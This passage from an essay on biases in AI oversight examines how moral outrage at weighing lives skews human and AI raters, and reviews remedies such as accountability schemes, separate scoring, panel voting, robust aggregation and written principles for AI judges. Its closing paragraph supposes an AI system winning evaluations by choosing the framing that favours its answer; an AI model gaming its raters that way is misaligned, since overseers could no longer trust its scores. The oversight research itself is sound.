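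The text described the deaths caused by the shortage alongside a remedy that many people find repugnant, and it still persuaded readers. This counts against the idea that openly discussing a taboo tradeoff always backfires. But the experiment measured support for a policy, not whether people thought the text was a good argument.

The survey's method could also help to measure raters' private opinions. Respondents saw a list of statements and reported only how many applied to them, not which ones. Some lists included an extra statement in favour of paying donors, and the difference between the average counts showed what share of people agreed with it. For example, averages of 2.1 without the statement and 2.7 with it would mean that 60% agreed. The same method could measure how many raters object to comparing lives, even if they worry about how a reviewer will see them.

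Information about how many more patients a policy would help won't change everyone's mind. In another survey on paying kidney donors, described by Econlib, 18% would switch from opposing payment to supporting it if it increased the supply of kidneys enough, but another 21% would oppose it even if it met all demand (both figures are apparently shares of everyone surveyed).

### Asking judges to explain how they decided

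Other remedies address the second link by trying to keep judges' reactions out of their verdicts. People under process accountability expect to explain how they reached a judgment, while people under outcome accountability answer only for whether it was right.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project, better at judging probabilities and more thorough in looking for information. These benefits don't directly concern moral outrage, but a rater who has to explain a low mark for the hospital answer might notice that they never checked its figures.

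Patil and his co-authors doubt that the results apply to real organisations. Participants in most of the experiments didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for objections from any side. People who know this can give the explanation that the evaluator will accept. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of staff at advertising agencies, found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answer to, instead of the most accurate information. A rater who thinks the reviewer dislikes putting a price on life may therefore write a careful defence of an answer that refuses to do so.

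Reviewers should therefore keep their view of the tradeoff to themselves. The tone of the request may also matter. Patil and his co-authors point out that a few words can turn a friendly question about someone's reasoning into a demand to defend it.

In the largest experiment on the subject, process accountability was less effective than outcome accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a ten-month forecasting tournament in which 1,850 people estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. The researchers randomly assigned them to be scored on their reasoning, their accuracy or both equally. The table shows the error of each group's averaged forecasts, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.5 to someone who always answers 50%.

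| What forecasters answered for | Average error |
|---|---|
| Quality of their reasoning | 0.33 |
| Both equally | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.28 |

Forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, and people who read their explanations became more accurate. A separate group with no accountability had an error of 0.41, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to it.

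Developers can hold raters accountable for accuracy only on questions whose answers the developers know. They could include hospital cases with known survival figures and pay raters for estimating those figures correctly. A rater whose outrage made them doubt accurate figures would then earn less. Developers can't score raters' judgments of the recommendation in the same way, so they may have to settle for asking raters to explain those judgments.

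### Rules that jurors did not follow

Experiments on mock juries suggest that telling raters not to penalise open weighing may not be enough. In the second of two experiments, Viscusi (2002) gave mock jurors model instructions designed to produce economically efficient punitive damages, and found that the jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them.

An efficient award makes a company bear the full cost of the harm it does. Suppose a company does $100,000 of harm to each of two people, but only one of them wins compensation. If it pays that person $100,000, it bears only half the cost, so the court should add $100,000 in punitive damages. If both victims were sure to win compensation, punitive damages would be unnecessary.

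People seem to reject the rule that penalties should rise as detection becomes less likely, as well as finding it hard to apply. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants learned how likely a wrongdoer was to be caught. This made no difference to the punitive damages they awarded, even when the researchers drew attention to it. In another experiment, a strong majority disapproved of officials who reduced penalties because detection was likely or raised them because it was unlikely. Participants cared how outrageous the conduct was, and a clearer explanation of the rule would not have changed that.

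Expertise helps somewhat. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues found that professional judges made many of the same errors as jurors but did better in some areas. Developers might get similar gains from hiring experienced hospital administrators as raters, though administrators have their own professional loyalties.

Viscusi's instructions required jurors to adopt a view of punishment that many of them reject. Developers could ask less of raters by telling them not to doubt a survival figure just because it appears in a comparison. A rater could follow that instruction and still believe that the hospital must never refuse a child. The jury experiments therefore don't show that this narrower instruction would fail, but developers should check whether raters follow it.

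### Scoring facts, logic and values separately

When a rater gives a single verdict, a moral objection can outweigh the facts without anyone being able to tell. If raters scored factual accuracy, validity and values separately, developers would be able to see the objection and decide how much it should count. Separate scoring affects the second link, and the weights developers choose affect the third.

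If a rater scores the two hospital answers out of 10, the one that calls a child's life priceless loses points on facts and logic because it ignores the other patients.

| | Facts | Logic | Values | Total | Total with values counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the patients | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Calls the child's life priceless | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 26 |

The comparison wins if the three scores count equally and loses if the values score counts twice. Separate scoring requires the developer to decide how much a moral objection should matter, by choosing a weight that others can see and criticise.

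The rater also has to keep the scores separate. If disapproval took two points off the comparison's marks for facts and two off its marks for logic, its total would fall to 17 and it would lose even with equal weights. Jurors make mistakes like this. They are supposed to decide whether a defendant is liable regardless of how badly the plaintiff was hurt, but *From Compassion to Compensation* (Bornstein, 1998) found that more severely injured plaintiffs were more likely to win when the evidence of liability was the same. The effect depended on participants' feelings towards the plaintiff. *Psychological issues in the civil trial* (Greene, 2021) describes the opposite error, in which mock jurors let the defendant's bad conduct influence how they assessed damages.

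Asking for separate ratings of an answer's figures, argument and recommendation may do little if the same person gives all three. Developers could instead assign each rating to a different group. One group would see only the figures, such as the cost and survival rate of each treatment. Another would see the argument in neutral terms, for example that one option helps two people, the other helps one, and the policy is to help as many as possible. Only the third group would read the whole answer and judge its recommendation.

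The first group would also need a list of relevant facts, such as the budget limit, and would have to mark whether each answer took them into account. If they checked only the claims an answer makes, they would miss what it omits. The answer that calls the child's life priceless, for example, might contain no false statements and so get full marks for accuracy.

AI systems could help with the factual scores. In a talk titled *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described work at Google DeepMind on an assistant that searches the web and writes a report for people checking an AI system's claims. Such help can make raters more accurate overall, but when the assistant is wrong, it can make them less accurate than they would be alone. When the assistant is right, raters may trust it too little. Bridgers's team was considering whether to show raters the assistant's verdict or only its evidence.

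In the hospital case, it seems safer for the assistant to show raters the budget than to tell them only that the comparison is misleading. Raters can use the budget to check whether the money is available, while the assistant's verdict might reflect its own aversion to weighing lives.

### What larger panels do

Combining the votes of several judges acts on the third link, because it changes the verdict that developers use as a reward. Voting increased accuracy in the debate experiments described earlier, but the three-judge example there showed that it backfires when most judges share a bias. The effect is stronger in larger panels. If each of nine independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

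P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. A judge with a λ of 2 picks the better hospital answer about 27% of the time, and a majority of nine such judges picks it about 6.5% of the time. The next table covers panels that mix these judges with judges who have no penalty and are right 73% of the time.

| Judges with the penalty, out of nine | Majority picks the better answer |
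|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 9 | 7% |

With three penalised judges, voting is still more accurate than picking one judge from the panel at random, who would be right 58% of the time. With six, voting lowers accuracy from 42% for a randomly picked judge to 29%. Adding more judges in the same proportions would make both effects larger.

Recruiting judges from different backgrounds helps only if some of them don't share the sacred value at stake. It might work for organ sales, to which libertarian students barely objected, but probably less well for a child's life, which nearly every community holds sacred. Developers could also use a questionnaire to exclude people with strong protected values, but that would exclude their legitimate moral objections along with their errors and leave developers deciding whose morality counts.

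Letting the panel talk first can strengthen the reaction its members already have. In the mock-jury experiment described earlier, which Sunstein ran with Schkade and Kahneman, discussion usually raised awards. The roughly 3,000 participants also rated from 0 to 8 how severely to punish a defendant. They then discussed the case in groups of six until they agreed on a rating. Where the median member had given a rating of 4 or more, the group usually chose a more severe one. Where the median was below 4, the group became more lenient. For example, groups became more severe towards the builder of a defective yacht on which a man nearly drowned, and more lenient in the case of a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped.

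Dollar awards rose even when members began with low figures. In the yacht case, the median award was $450,000 for individuals and $1 million for juries. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most generous member had wanted beforehand. One jury whose members had wanted between $200,000 and $10 million settled on $15 million. Juries that began in close agreement shifted as much as those that began far apart, so choosing a panel with a range of opinions might not prevent the increase.

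Raters of AI answers produce something closer to the punishment ratings than to the dollar awards. The punishment ratings suggest that discussion would lower a panel's opinion of the hospital answer that compares patients if most members found it outrageous, but might raise it if most were only slightly bothered. Developers who want the benefits of discussion could record each judge's verdict beforehand and compare it with the verdict afterward.

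### AI judges and written principles

Replacing human raters with AI models would remove human anger, but its effects might remain because the models learned from human writing and often from human ratings. In the experiments described earlier, the models' judgments favored one side of questions they had labeled debatable, and some models favored inaction more strongly than people did.

Developers can make panels of AI judges resistant to a few bad members by changing how they combine the scores. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that a single corrupted judge can distort a simple average of the panel's scores without limit. Its method instead uses robust statistics, which reduce the influence of extreme scores, and tolerates corruption in up to half of the panel. In tests where 30% of the judges were corrupted, three small models using this method beat the best single large one.

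This wouldn't remove the effect of a shared taboo, and the median, a simpler robust method, shows why. If five judges score the hospital answer 8, 8, 7, 7 and 0, the average is 6 and the median is 7, so the one outraged judge has little effect on the median. If three of them share the outrage and the scores are 8, 7, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 4 and the median is 2, so the two judges who were right have little effect on it.

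A developer can also give an AI judge written principles, such as an instruction not to mark an answer down for comparing lives if the comparison is accurate and relevant. People can inspect and criticize a written principle more easily than a rater's unspoken reaction. The developer can also change the principle and have the same judge score the same answers again to see what the change did.

A principle may also overcorrect. A judge that rewards comparison everywhere would favour an answer that weighs a dying child against other patients, even when the child's mother has asked only how to cope. Or the judge might follow the principle's wording but still penalise the comparison under another heading, such as tone. To catch both problems, a developer could test the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in whether they weigh the options openly, including some pairs for questions where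 weighing is out of place.

Written principles also give one company's view of a moral question much more influence, because a single sentence can affect every score. A thousand raters may share a bias, but they usually disagree about something. This is a reason to limit such principles to errors of fact and logic and to let judges reject a recommendation on moral grounds.

The UK AI Security Institute lists many of these remedies as open questions in its research agenda. It asks whether pooling judgments, discussion, more time to reflect or help from weaker AI systems would reduce systematic human error. The institute assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know. That assumption fits a claim about survival rates better than the question of whether a hospital should keep a promise to a child.

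The agenda also calls for experiments on whether small changes in the input to an oversight method produce large changes in its results. Researchers could test this with the hospital case by giving all judges the same budget sheet, but describing the choice to some as a million dollars for one child and to others as one child or two patients. If the winning answer changed with the description while judges' beliefs about the figures stayed the same, an AI system could win by choosing the description that favors its answer.
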